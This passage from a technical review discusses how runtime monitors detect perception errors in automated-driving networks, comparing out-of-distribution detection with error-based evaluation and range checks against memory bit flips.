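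Near-collisions accumulate much faster. At the rate in the Swedish data, a thousand cars that each drive 100 kilometres a day would produce more than 5,000 peaks above 0.17 in two and a half days. If the manufacturer ran an ordinary statistical test every day, each repetition would add another chance of a false alarm. Åsljung uses sequential tests, which correct for this. Medical researchers use them to stop a trial early when a treatment proves harmful.

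Åsljung tested the monitor in a simulation of a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, and compared it with counting actual failures. The monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner and significantly reduced the risk to the simulated fleet.

The simulation also showed that the usual brake threat number can be too pessimistic. It assumes that both vehicles keep their current acceleration, which is often wrong when a car cuts in ahead. Åsljung also calculated a version afterwards from what the vehicles actually did, which registered about a quarter as many failures and reduced the risk by a similar amount. A fleet monitor can use this version because it doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second. But because it works after the event, it can't reject individual outputs, and passengers will already have travelled in the faulty vehicles by the time it raises an alarm.

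### Errors that leave no trace

Fleet statistics cover only the kinds of collision that the metric describes. The 2017 work dealt with rear-end collisions and human drivers. Later work simulated automated driving, but only with other vehicles as obstacles. A complete monitor would also need metrics for pedestrians, junctions and leaving the road, and a given value would have to indicate the same level of danger in every metric.

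Some causes of collisions produce no near-collisions beforehand. Nilsson and colleagues give the example of a driver's heart attack or, for an automated car, the failure of a control unit. Some perception faults also give no such warning. A network that detects objects a little late will often make the car brake hard, which will show in the tail of the brake threat numbers. But if the network detects everything promptly except overturned lorries, those numbers will not reveal the fault until the car meets one.

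The metric also depends on the perception system it is meant to assess. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, notes that the sensors' interpretation of the surroundings always contains errors, and that the effect of these errors on the estimates still needs investigation. Missed objects are the most worrying case. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian, the system computes no distance or closing speed for them, so the vehicle can pass within centimetres without recording a near-collision. Conversely, a phantom obstacle can produce a high brake threat number on an empty road.

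Researchers can avoid this dependence in a simulator, where they know the position of every object. *Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, a study from the University of Gothenburg, trains an object detector on images from the CARLA driving simulator, fits several extreme value models to the detector's incorrect detections, and examines how the extremes depend on speed. On the road, a second sensor can partly replace the object positions that a simulator provides, if it doesn't miss the same objects as the first.

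Plausibility rules can check individual outputs immediately, but many wrong outputs are physically possible. Detecting the person printed on the side of a taxi as a pedestrian may not break any of these rules. If the network misses a real pedestrian in every image, its output still describes a street scene that breaks no physical law and contains no flicker. Developers could write a rule to catch that error only if they knew that somebody should be there.

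## The case for judging a monitor by the errors it catches

During development, engineers know who should be in the picture because people have labelled the images. They can run any monitor on these images, whether its limits come from observed ranges, a tail model or physics, and count how many of the network's wrong outputs it rejects. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by this count.

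Most researchers have measured how well a monitor separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than the errors it catches. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 published monitors and the events each one captures. Ten capture unfamiliar inputs of some kind, and only three capture wrong outputs. They even put the activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues under unfamiliar inputs, although its inventors tested it on errors.

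Guérin and colleagues regard detecting unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for detecting errors. The proxy assumes that a network learns to handle exactly the inputs its training data covers. If that were true, the network would be right on every familiar input and wrong on every other, so both tests would give the same result.

### Two targets for the same monitor

Let Ω(x) be the right answer for an input x, and f(x) the network's answer. The scope of the network is the set of inputs on which it is right:

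D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect error monitor accepts exactly the inputs in D_f, those the model f handles correctly, and rejects the rest. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. In out-of-distribution detection, a perfect monitor accepts exactly the inputs in D_ID, those drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

D_f depends on the network. If a supplier retrains the network on the same images and it now mistakes a different set of vans for lorries, D_f changes while D_ID stays the same. A test of out-of-distribution detection therefore can't show whether the network has got better or worse.

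Detecting out-of-distribution inputs conflicts with detecting errors when the network handles an unfamiliar input correctly. If the network still finds every car in a snowy street, a perfect out-of-distribution monitor raises a false alarm by rejecting the output. The two targets also conflict when the network gets an ordinary input wrong, because the same monitor accepts the error. Rejecting objects from a class that the network never learned is never a false alarm, since the network can't be right about them, but the monitor still misses errors on ordinary inputs.

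Both names refer to ways of testing, not kinds of monitor, so engineers can test the same box monitor against either target. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a similar proposal by Averly and Chao, who use each network's prediction results to define which inputs are unfamiliar to it.

### Nobody can say where "unusual" begins

Guérin and colleagues tested a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on brightened test images from CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0.937 on the original images, 0.804 when they raised the brightness by a factor of 2, 0.552 at a factor of 3 and 0.379 at a factor of 4. At a factor of 2 the images look different from the training data, but the network still classifies four in five correctly. The decline in accuracy has no clear point at which the images stop being ordinary.

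If an image counted as familiar only when it lay between the training images in the mathematical sense, almost no ordinary test images would qualify, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed. Only the training images themselves would be clearly familiar. Researchers therefore treat test images as familiar and images from other sources as unfamiliar by convention. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead groups test images by how much they differ from the training data.

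Engineers could also call a set of images unfamiliar if the network's accuracy on it falls below a threshold such as 0.6. This definition is unambiguous once they choose the threshold, but it applies to a whole set, and a monitor has to judge each image. It also depends on the network's errors, and the other target is already based on them.

### What a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss

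The main experiment tests whether the stand-in is good enough in practice. Guérin and colleagues used three sets of small images as ordinary data, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three contained only new classes, three were altered copies of the ordinary images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. This gave 27 datasets, and using each with two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

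Before testing any real monitor, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was easy because they knew which set each image came from. It rejected every image from the unusual set and accepted every ordinary one. They then counted how many of the network's errors it had rejected.

For new classes, the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93. In a typical scenario, a detector that perfectly separated new classes from ordinary images still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. Recall was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision was 1 for new classes because the network can't correctly label a class it hasn't learned. It was considerably lower for altered images and attacks because the network often classified altered images correctly.

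The brightness figures make it possible to work through one case. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and at an accuracy of 0.937 the network gets 630 of them wrong. The table combines them with 10,000 unusual images:

| Unusual images | Errors on them | Recall of the perfect detector | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| Brightness × 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| Brightness × 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
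| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

In every row the detector misses the same 630 errors. Recall rises only because the unusual images produce more errors for it to catch. Testing on equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images also makes recall look higher than it would be in use. If a car met 100 objects of new classes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the same detector would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. The rarer unusual inputs are, the less a monitor that looks only for them can reduce the total number of errors, although the few it catches may be the dangerous ones.

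### The ranking of monitors depends on the target

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two use the values in the last hidden layer. These are the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues and the Mahalanobis distance from the average of each class. The other four use the logits. Two of them are the highest softmax probability and an energy score that condenses all the logits into one number. The other two are the same scores with ReAct, which caps the highest values in the last hidden layer before the network computes its logits.

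A Wilcoxon test on each pair of monitors checked whether one did consistently better than the other across the 54 scenarios. The results depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or unusual images. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall of the six for errors, but it did not stand out in this way for unusual images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for errors. A developer who chose a monitor based on published out-of-distribution results could therefore pick the wrong one.

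All monitors except the box monitor need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues set each threshold to get the best balance of precision and recall. Their comparison therefore shows how well these monitors could perform with an ideal threshold, which no developer has before deployment.

### Removing misclassified training images

The choice of target also affects how engineers build a monitor. They should fit it to all the training images if it is meant to recognize familiar inputs, but leave out the images the network gets wrong if it is meant to recognize correct outputs. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, about 0.25%.

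A few misclassified training images can still matter to a box monitor, because one stray value can move the edge of the box. In the earlier two-unit example, the interval for one unit ran from 0.27 to 0.39, and the monitor rejected a value of 0.42. A single misclassified training image with a value of 0.6 would extend the interval to 0.6, and the monitor would then accept 0.42.

Henzinger and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues had already left out such images. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of leaving them out, using a box monitor without clusters. Over the 54 scenarios, mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and mean precision stayed at 0.68. The gain was consistent enough that it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹), but it is small compared with the variation between scenarios, across which recall had a standard deviation of almost 0.2. The same test showed a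 slight loss of precision, too small to appear in the rounded averages. The change adds no overhead, so developers have little reason not to make it.

### Labels for rare cases

Counting errors requires labels, and labelled corner cases are scarce by definition. Researchers can test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs with a batch of images they know came from outside the training data, but to test whether it catches errors on overturned lorries, they have to find images of overturned lorries and mark where each one is.

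Guérin and colleagues can answer part of this, because their six monitors learn only from the network's training data and need labelled errors only for testing. But testing on ordinary labelled images provides little evidence about rare ones. Ferreira and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, therefore use the categories of unusual input to choose test images, while still scoring monitors by the errors. They want a safety analysis to identify every threat the system may face, such as fog, a failing sensor or an unknown kind of object, and developers to include each one in the test data.

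### Outputs that are right by luck

A network can also be right by chance. Suppose a classifier that can output only "car" or "truck" receives an image too dark to show anything and outputs "car". It will be right about half the time, and by the definition of D_f a perfect monitor should accept those correct outputs, although most engineers would want it to reject every output for such images.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends this position for images whose alterations make the task invalid. It argues that the output is then best discarded as unreliable, though it concedes that there is no universal definition of when an alteration makes the task invalid. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) goes further and gives "out-of-model-scope" another meaning. An input is in scope if the network's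 internal values contain the meaningful features on which its output normally depends. If those features are missing, the aircraft should discard the output, however confident the network is and even if the output is correct.

The objection is sound for a single output, but it matters less over a large test, where a network that guesses will be wrong on some images as well as right on others. If the test contains 1,000 of the dark images, a monitor that rejects them all catches about 500 errors and raises about 500 false alarms, a precision of 50%. Few of the monitors described so far do as well on ordinary images. The objection still holds where a network is nearly always right for a bad reason, for example because every runway in the test images happens to lie in the same part of the frame. Counting errors can't reveal that weakness until a runway appears elsewhere in the frame.

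### Warnings about conditions

Drivers slow down in fog before they misjudge anything, and a monitor that recognizes fog could make a car do the same. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a related case for checking whole images. Methods that flag individual unfamiliar pixels raise many false alarms and perform worse outside the conditions they were trained for, so a vehicle needs another check for when it can rely on them.

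The best evidence for this reply comes from Dario and colleagues, among them three of the researchers who made the original argument. They compared their logit boxes with their check of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, on the runway images and on corrupted copies. The percentages below follow from their results:

| Test images | Images with an error | Image check: errors caught | Image check: correct outputs rejected | Logit boxes: errors caught | Logit boxes: correct outputs rejected |
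|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Medium defocus | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |

Within each row, the image check rejects correct and wrong outputs at almost the same rate, so it barely helps identify which outputs are wrong. It is useful because it distinguishes between rows, accepting most unaltered images and rejecting all noisy ones, on which the detector fails three times in five. The logit boxes are better at separating wrong outputs from correct ones on unaltered images, but in noise they reject correct outputs six times as often as wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting at random.

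These results support building both kinds of monitor, as Dario and colleagues recommend. Only a count of errors revealed that the image check was useful in noise and nearly useless on unaltered images, so the results don't support going back to unfamiliarity as the measure of success. The test set had to include defocus and noise to show this, as Ferreira and colleagues would require. Combining the two monitors with a check on the aircraft's position and attitude caught 48% of the errors on unaltered images, but rejected 39% of the correct outputs.

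### Larger classifiers

The 2022 experiments used small images and networks that are now old, but *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) confirmed their main point on ImageNet. Judged by the errors they catch, elaborate out-of-distribution detectors do about as well as, or worse than, the highest softmax probability. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies with the same result.

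Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested newer networks on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet images and images of new classes. They accepted outputs in order of their score, from the most trusted down, and averaged the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. Any accepted image of a new class counted as wrong. For DeiT-B, a transformer network, the averages were:

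| Score | Similar new classes | Plainly different new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| OpenMax | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis together | 22.6% | 7.7% |

OpenMax does far worse here than the plain softmax probability it was meant to replace. Using two scores with separate thresholds helps, mostly when the new classes are clearly different. With DINOv3 ViT-L, a large pretrained network, the softmax probability gave 16.8% and 4.8%, and adding ReAct lowered these to 14.6% and 3.9%. The combined figures are optimistic because the thresholds are the best pair for the test data, which means the result can't be worse than with a single score.

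*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same division of labour for brain recordings. Accuracy fell almost to chance on unfamiliar recordings, which a dedicated detector was good at finding. Among familiar recordings, the softmax probability was a much better guide to errors than the detector.

Part of the reason may be that many "out-of-distribution" scores never measured unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, although they do want to detect new inputs. Scores based on features or logits measure whether the network's internal values are unusual or its prediction is uncertain. They trained a network on aircraft, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs produced nearly the same internal values as the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated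 the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, little better than guessing. Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, no score based on the network's features could bring the error down to 5% on a hard ImageNet test.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports results for 21 detectors and 56 versions of one network. The detectors separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified ordinary ones about 10 points better than from misclassified ordinary ones. This is a defect by the out-of-distribution standard, since misclassified images are still familiar, but an advantage for a monitor in a vehicle, which should reject misclassified outputs.

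### Segmentation and object detection

In segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel, the evidence comes mainly from medicine. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks segmented some scans from unfamiliar sources well and failed on several ordinary ones, especially in the kidney-tumour and Covid data. In both cases, the goal of flagging unfamiliar scans conflicts with the goal of flagging errors.

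For object detectors, an image's unfamiliarity can be a very poor predictor of error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) monitored YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. They counted an image as unsafe if the detector missed even one person. One of their baselines, GRAM, is a range check that records the smallest and largest correlations between the detector's internal channels on error-free training images, then flags any image with correlations outside that range. It separated unsafe from safe images with an AUROC of 52.5%, barely better than guessing, and two other out-of-distribution scores reached 53.3% and 54.3%.

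Their own monitor reached 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and learns from labelled failures to place the two sets of values close together when the detector has found everyone. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without a monitor and 65.4% with the range check.

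The comparison is uneven because only this monitor learned from examples of errors, but the error labels alone don't explain the difference. A monitor that learned from the same labels but used only DINO's values reached 69.1%, and one that combined both networks more conventionally reached 83.7%. The photographs contain four people on average, and a crowd offers more chances to miss somebody, so part of the monitor's success may come from recognizing crowds.

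On cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar styles, the gap narrowed, with 80.3% against 68.9% for the best out-of-distribution score. On sketches and handmade figures, out-of-distribution scores did better when measured by the share of people found in accepted images. Unfamiliarity is a better proxy for error when the images are unusual.

Results from driving are less encouraging. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored CenterPoint, which detects objects in lidar data, on 6,019 test frames from the nuScenes driving dataset. In 918 frames, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Using the detector's highest confidence score to flag these frames was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.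 Measuring how far the detector's internal values were from those for error-free frames gave 0.617. A monitor trained on 3,040 frames with errors gave 0.686 from one frame and 0.704 from four consecutive frames.

The trained monitor is therefore better than the unfamiliarity score, but still weak. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it must also reject 75.9% of the frames without one, raising about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. At 50% recall, it raises about 460 correct alarms and 1,220 false ones. Engineers can measure how good a monitor is by choosing the right target, but this doesn't make errors easy to detect.

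Yatbaz and colleagues also trained the monitor to predict misses in later frames. Its AUROC was 0.697 for misses half a second ahead and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds ahead, about as good as for the current frame. Engineers can therefore judge early warnings by the errors they catch too, although some of these predictions may succeed only because the detector keeps missing the same object.

Judging monitors by the errors they catch can also change where engineers attach them. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict large errors in a network that draws lane maps and in one that plans the car's path. For the maps, a monitor using internal values reached an AUROC of 0.780, while one using only the network's outputs reached 0.825. For the planner, a monitor using internal values reached 0.868, while one using the planned path, the car's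 motion and the driving command reached 0.924. Adding internal values to the better monitor in each case did not clearly improve it.

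## Which perception failures produce extreme values

A range check catches an error only if whatever caused it also pushes a monitored value out of its usual range. A memory fault can push a value out by dozens of orders of magnitude, but the network may miss a pedestrian while every value stays in its usual range.

### Flipped bits in memory

The strongest evidence for range checks comes from faults in the computer rather than difficult scenes. A network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored as bits in memory, and cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched the networks of a production driver-assistance system for vulnerable bits and found flips that lead to unintended acceleration or steering.

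The standard 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Together they represent the value

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

Flipping the leading exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its exponent is 122, or 01111010 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on the bit:

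| Flipped exponent bit | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 1 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Second | 1 to 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Sixth | 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Eighth | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |

Only the first of these flips is likely to change the network's answer. The second removes one weight out of millions, and the last two change the weight modestly. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that nearly all the weights in three image classifiers are small numbers whose first exponent bit is 0 and whose next three are almost always 1. So when a flipped weight bit causes an error, it is nearly always because the flip produced an enormous value.

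To set the limits, they recorded the largest values in each protected layer on about 143,000 training images. In ResNet-50 the limits ranged from 1 to 45, depending on the layer. They then flipped one random bit per test image, either in a weight or in an activation. Between 1.3% and 2.4% of the flips silently turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the range check caught almost all of these errors:

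| Network | Location of the fault | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Activation | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | Activation | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | Weight | 98.9% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Activation | 99.4% | 91.3% |

Precision is lower for some activation faults because a single activation can exceed its limit without changing the answer. Without faults, the check raised no alarms on the test images. By comparison, the logit ranges for the runway detector caught only about 20% of its errors.

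### Repairing the corrupted value

The check also identifies the corrupted value, so the system can replace it and carry on. This is known as range restriction. The simplest version, Ranger, resets the value to the limit it exceeded, while another, Clipper, resets it to zero. Geissler and colleagues compared them after flipping ten bits in the weights, choosing only among the sign and exponent bits. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

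| Network | No protection | Reset to the limit | Reset to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

The difference probably arises because a convolutional layer applies the same weight at every position in the image, so one corrupted weight can push a whole map of activations over the limit. Resetting them to zero removes the false response, whereas resetting them to the limit leaves a map at full strength, which has the same effect on later layers as a strong response to some feature.

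The researchers also retrained ResNet-50 to recognize road users in traffic-camera images. After ten bit flips in its activations, the network misclassified 20.1% of the images. It made dangerous errors, such as labelling a pedestrian as background, on 15.5% of all images. Resetting out-of-range values to zero brought both error rates close to zero.

These results apply to number formats with eight exponent bits. Many small, low-power computers run networks in eight-bit integers instead. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that range limits gave these networks no protection against deliberate bit flips. Each layer already clips its output to a fixed range, so a corrupted value ends up at the edge of that range, where correct values also occur.

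### Noise, blur and low contrast

Camera noise or an out-of-focus lens affects the whole image, so it changes many activations slightly instead of making a few of them enormous. Suppose the five filters in a layer normally give totals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the highest total in development was 60. A memory fault might change the last total to 10³⁰ and leave the others unchanged. Noise might change the totals to 14, 25, 34, 45 and 55. All five are different, but the largest is still below 60, so the output passes a check on the maximum.

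Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a monitor for both patterns. The monitor adds up each filter's activations over the image, then takes 11 quantiles of these totals, from the minimum to the maximum. It compares each quantile with the range seen on a fifth of the training images. A decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, then detects whether a fault has corrupted the output and, if so, identifies the kind of fault.

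For YOLOv3, an object detector with 75 convolutional layers, this gives 825 quantiles. On images from the KITTI driving dataset, the monitor caught 99.2% of the errors with a precision of 97.4%. A fault counted as an error if it made the detector miss an additional object or report an additional one that was not there.

The researchers then removed quantiles until only three were left, from two layers. Recall was still 96.8% and precision 92.0%. In most networks, one of the monitored layers has to be near the end, because a memory fault can occur in any layer and a monitor can't detect faults in layers after the one it monitors. The other should be in the first half, which helps the monitor distinguish bad images from memory faults. For object detectors, these small monitors added between 0.3% and 1.6% to the computing time.

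The test was favourable because the decision tree was trained on the same kinds of fault it later had to detect, and because faulty images outnumbered fault-free ones by about two to one. On the road, faults would be far rarer, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false. On average, the monitor wrongly assigned between 0.2% and 0.4% of images to any given class of fault. At ten images a second, even 0.2% would mean a false alarm every 50 seconds.

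### Unfamiliar objects with ordinary scores

Suppose a classifier that knows only cars, trucks and buses receives a picture of a horse-drawn carriage, and its logits are 8, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, so softmax gives "car" a probability of

2,981 / (2,981 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.997

A real car might also get a score of 0.997. If real cars typically produce logits between 6 and 12, the logit of 8 is ordinary too, so a monitor on either value accepts the output.

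*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this. For one ImageNet class, the top logit averaged 8.959 on 40 images that belonged to the class and 8.143 on 40 images of unknown objects that the network assigned to it. The unknown images were the ones on which the network was most confident, so typical unknown objects are easier to distinguish, but a monitor is most needed for these confident mistakes. Such mistakes are most likely when the new object resembles a known one, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

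Rabinowitz and colleagues explain why an object's unusual features may barely affect the logit. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and many of the weights are close to zero because those features aren't needed to identify the class. If the carriage produces an activation of 10 in a unit that responds to animal legs, and that unit's weight for "car" is 0.01, the unit adds only 0.1 to the logit.

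Their method therefore compares both the activations and the weighted activations with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled top logit. On the same images, this score averaged 0.647 for known objects and 0.369 for unknown ones, a much wider relative gap than the one between the logits.

Errors on familiar objects also have little effect on the range of internal values. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, GRAM, the range check on correlations between channels, was no better than chance at separating misclassified ImageNet images from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 50.0%. Using the highest softmax probability for the same task gave an AUROC of 84.8%. When a network can't clearly distinguish a car from a truck, the winning class usually has a narrow lead, and neither logit has to be extreme.

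### Weak responses to unfamiliar objects

When an unfamiliar object does change the internal values, it often makes them smaller. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that successful detectors of new objects mostly detect the absence of familiar features, such as wheels and windscreens. That absence lowers the logit of every class.

Researchers trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and showed it all ten. Images of known classes produced about ten activations above 1 on average, and images of new classes produced about six. To find out which activations were responsible for lower logits, the researchers used photographs in which someone had outlined each object. They blurred the object, left the background sharp, and noted which activations changed.

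The lowest top logit for any new object was 7.5 below the average for the class the network chose. Weak responses from units that normally respond to that class and raise its logit accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall, and units that should have been inactive but weren't added another 1.1. Across the 857 images of new objects, weak responses from familiar features likewise accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

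An upper limit can't detect a weak response, and a lower limit on each unit rarely can either. The smallest possible value after a ReLU is zero, and most units will have output zero on at least one development image. Their recorded ranges then start at zero and include even the weakest response.

Engineers can instead set a lower limit on a quantity that combines many units, such as the top logit or the number of active units. In the CIFAR-10 test, the top logit separated known from new classes with an AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 59.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

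A lower limit also produces false alarms, because a car half hidden by a hedge shows fewer familiar features, just as a new object does. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects to imitate this loss of features, the AUROC for separating them from new objects fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The limit also fails when a familiar object appears in the same image, because that object produces a high logit by itself. Street scenes nearly always contain a familiar object. Dietterich and Guyer recommend detecting objects first and scoring each one separately, but this works only if the detector draws a box around the unfamiliar object.

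### Strong responses to unfamiliar objects

Other experiments found high activations where the familiarity hypothesis would predict low ones. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs of things outside its classes, and some units responded far more strongly than usual. ReAct caps activations to remove these peaks.

For example, suppose three units have equal weights of 1 and each activation is capped at 1. A familiar image gives activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.2, and an unfamiliar one gives 0.4, 0.5 and 6. Without the cap, the sums are 2.9 and 6.9, so the unfamiliar image looks like the better match. With the cap, they are 2.7 and 1.9, so a lower limit set between those sums can separate the two images.

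Without the cap, the network accepted 55.7% of one set of unfamiliar nature photographs, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The cap reduced this to 20.4%. This is limited evidence for range checks, because the best cap was a value that 10% of familiar activations exceed, so many of the activations it cuts are well inside the range seen in development. A cap that only 1% of familiar activations exceed gave about half the benefit, on average over four sets of unfamiliar images.

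Later studies also disagree on whether unfamiliar images raise or lower activations. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found in *DAVIS* that, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, each filter's peak activation was lower on pictures of textures than on familiar images. In one detector, replacing each filter's average with its peak cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 30.9% to 10.5%. With Swin-B, a newer network trained on ImageNet, using the peaks in a nearest-neighbour detector reduced that share only from 69.1% to 66.7%.

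*Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural unfamiliar images tend to produce larger activations overall than ImageNet images do. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, because unknown objects produce larger activations than some known classes and smaller activations than others. PostMax divides the top logit by the overall size of the activations, which helps only if unknown objects produce larger activations. This limitation may explain why PostMax ranked first on African wildlife and last on Swedish wildlife.

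Training partly explains why unfamiliar objects raise the monitored values in some networks and lower them in others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* kept the network design and the dataset fixed and varied only the training method. Methods such as blending two training images into one improved accuracy but changed the activation patterns that ReAct depends on, and ReAct's results got markedly worse as accuracy rose. Engineers therefore have to measure which effect occurs in their own network.

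### Missed objects

A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box for that person, so an output monitor has nothing to check. Internally, the detector typically scores thousands of candidate boxes across the image and drops those below a confidence threshold. Nearly all the candidates contain only road, sky or buildings, so scores near zero are the most common. If the box around the pedestrian also scores 0.05, that wrong score looks like thousands of correct ones.

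A missed object can still appear in the network's raw output with a score just below the detection threshold. The runway detector's threshold is 0.695, for instance, so an object that scored 0.6 would be discarded. Lowering the threshold would recover that object but also let in more false detections.

Missed objects are easier to detect when the whole image is degraded, because noise or blur shifts activations everywhere. The shift can still be too small to detect, as it was for Hashemi and colleagues' Gaussian monitor when the noise was weak. In a clear image, a single missed pedestrian affects only a few positions, and monitors that combine values from the whole image largely average the effect away.

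Monitors trained on labelled misses do somewhat better than measures of unfamiliarity, as Yatbaz and colleagues found with lidar data. Yatbaz also led a 2024 study, described by Schotschneider and colleagues, that used the activations of two lidar detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, to look for missed objects. Activations from earlier layers gave better results than those from the final layer.

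A possible reason is that early layers respond to the laser points an object reflects, whereas later layers keep mainly information about the objects the detector will report. By the final layer, the activations for an object the detector misses may be similar to those for empty road. If so, a range check near the output, where most of these monitors operate, is in the wrong place to find missed objects.

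Dietterich and Guyer propose a separate detector that would find any region of an image that looks interesting, whatever its class. If the main network's familiar features responded weakly in that region, the monitor would raise an alarm. They present this as a direction for research and haven't tested it.

### Patterns that distort distance

Some errors produce a wrong value that is within the normal range. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes such an error in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. When a surface has a repeated pattern, such as the bars of a fence, many points look alike, and the software can match the wrong ones and calculate a false distance.

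In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind interpreted part of it as closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that such errors can also occur without an attacker.

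The university's announcement doesn't give the false distances, but they were probably within the normal range. A car brakes for an obstacle at a distance where a real vehicle would be a danger, and such distances are common in traffic. Stereo software also usually searches only for matches within a fixed range of distances, so even a wrong match gives a distance in that range.

Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and the system places part of its rear at 12 metres. Both distances are common, but it is implausible for part of a car's rear to be 8 metres closer than the rest, so a rule about vehicle shapes could catch the error. Radar would also give a different distance from the cameras. A check for impossible speeds would help if the distance jumped from 20 to 12 metres, but not if the pattern had distorted the distance since the car first came into view.

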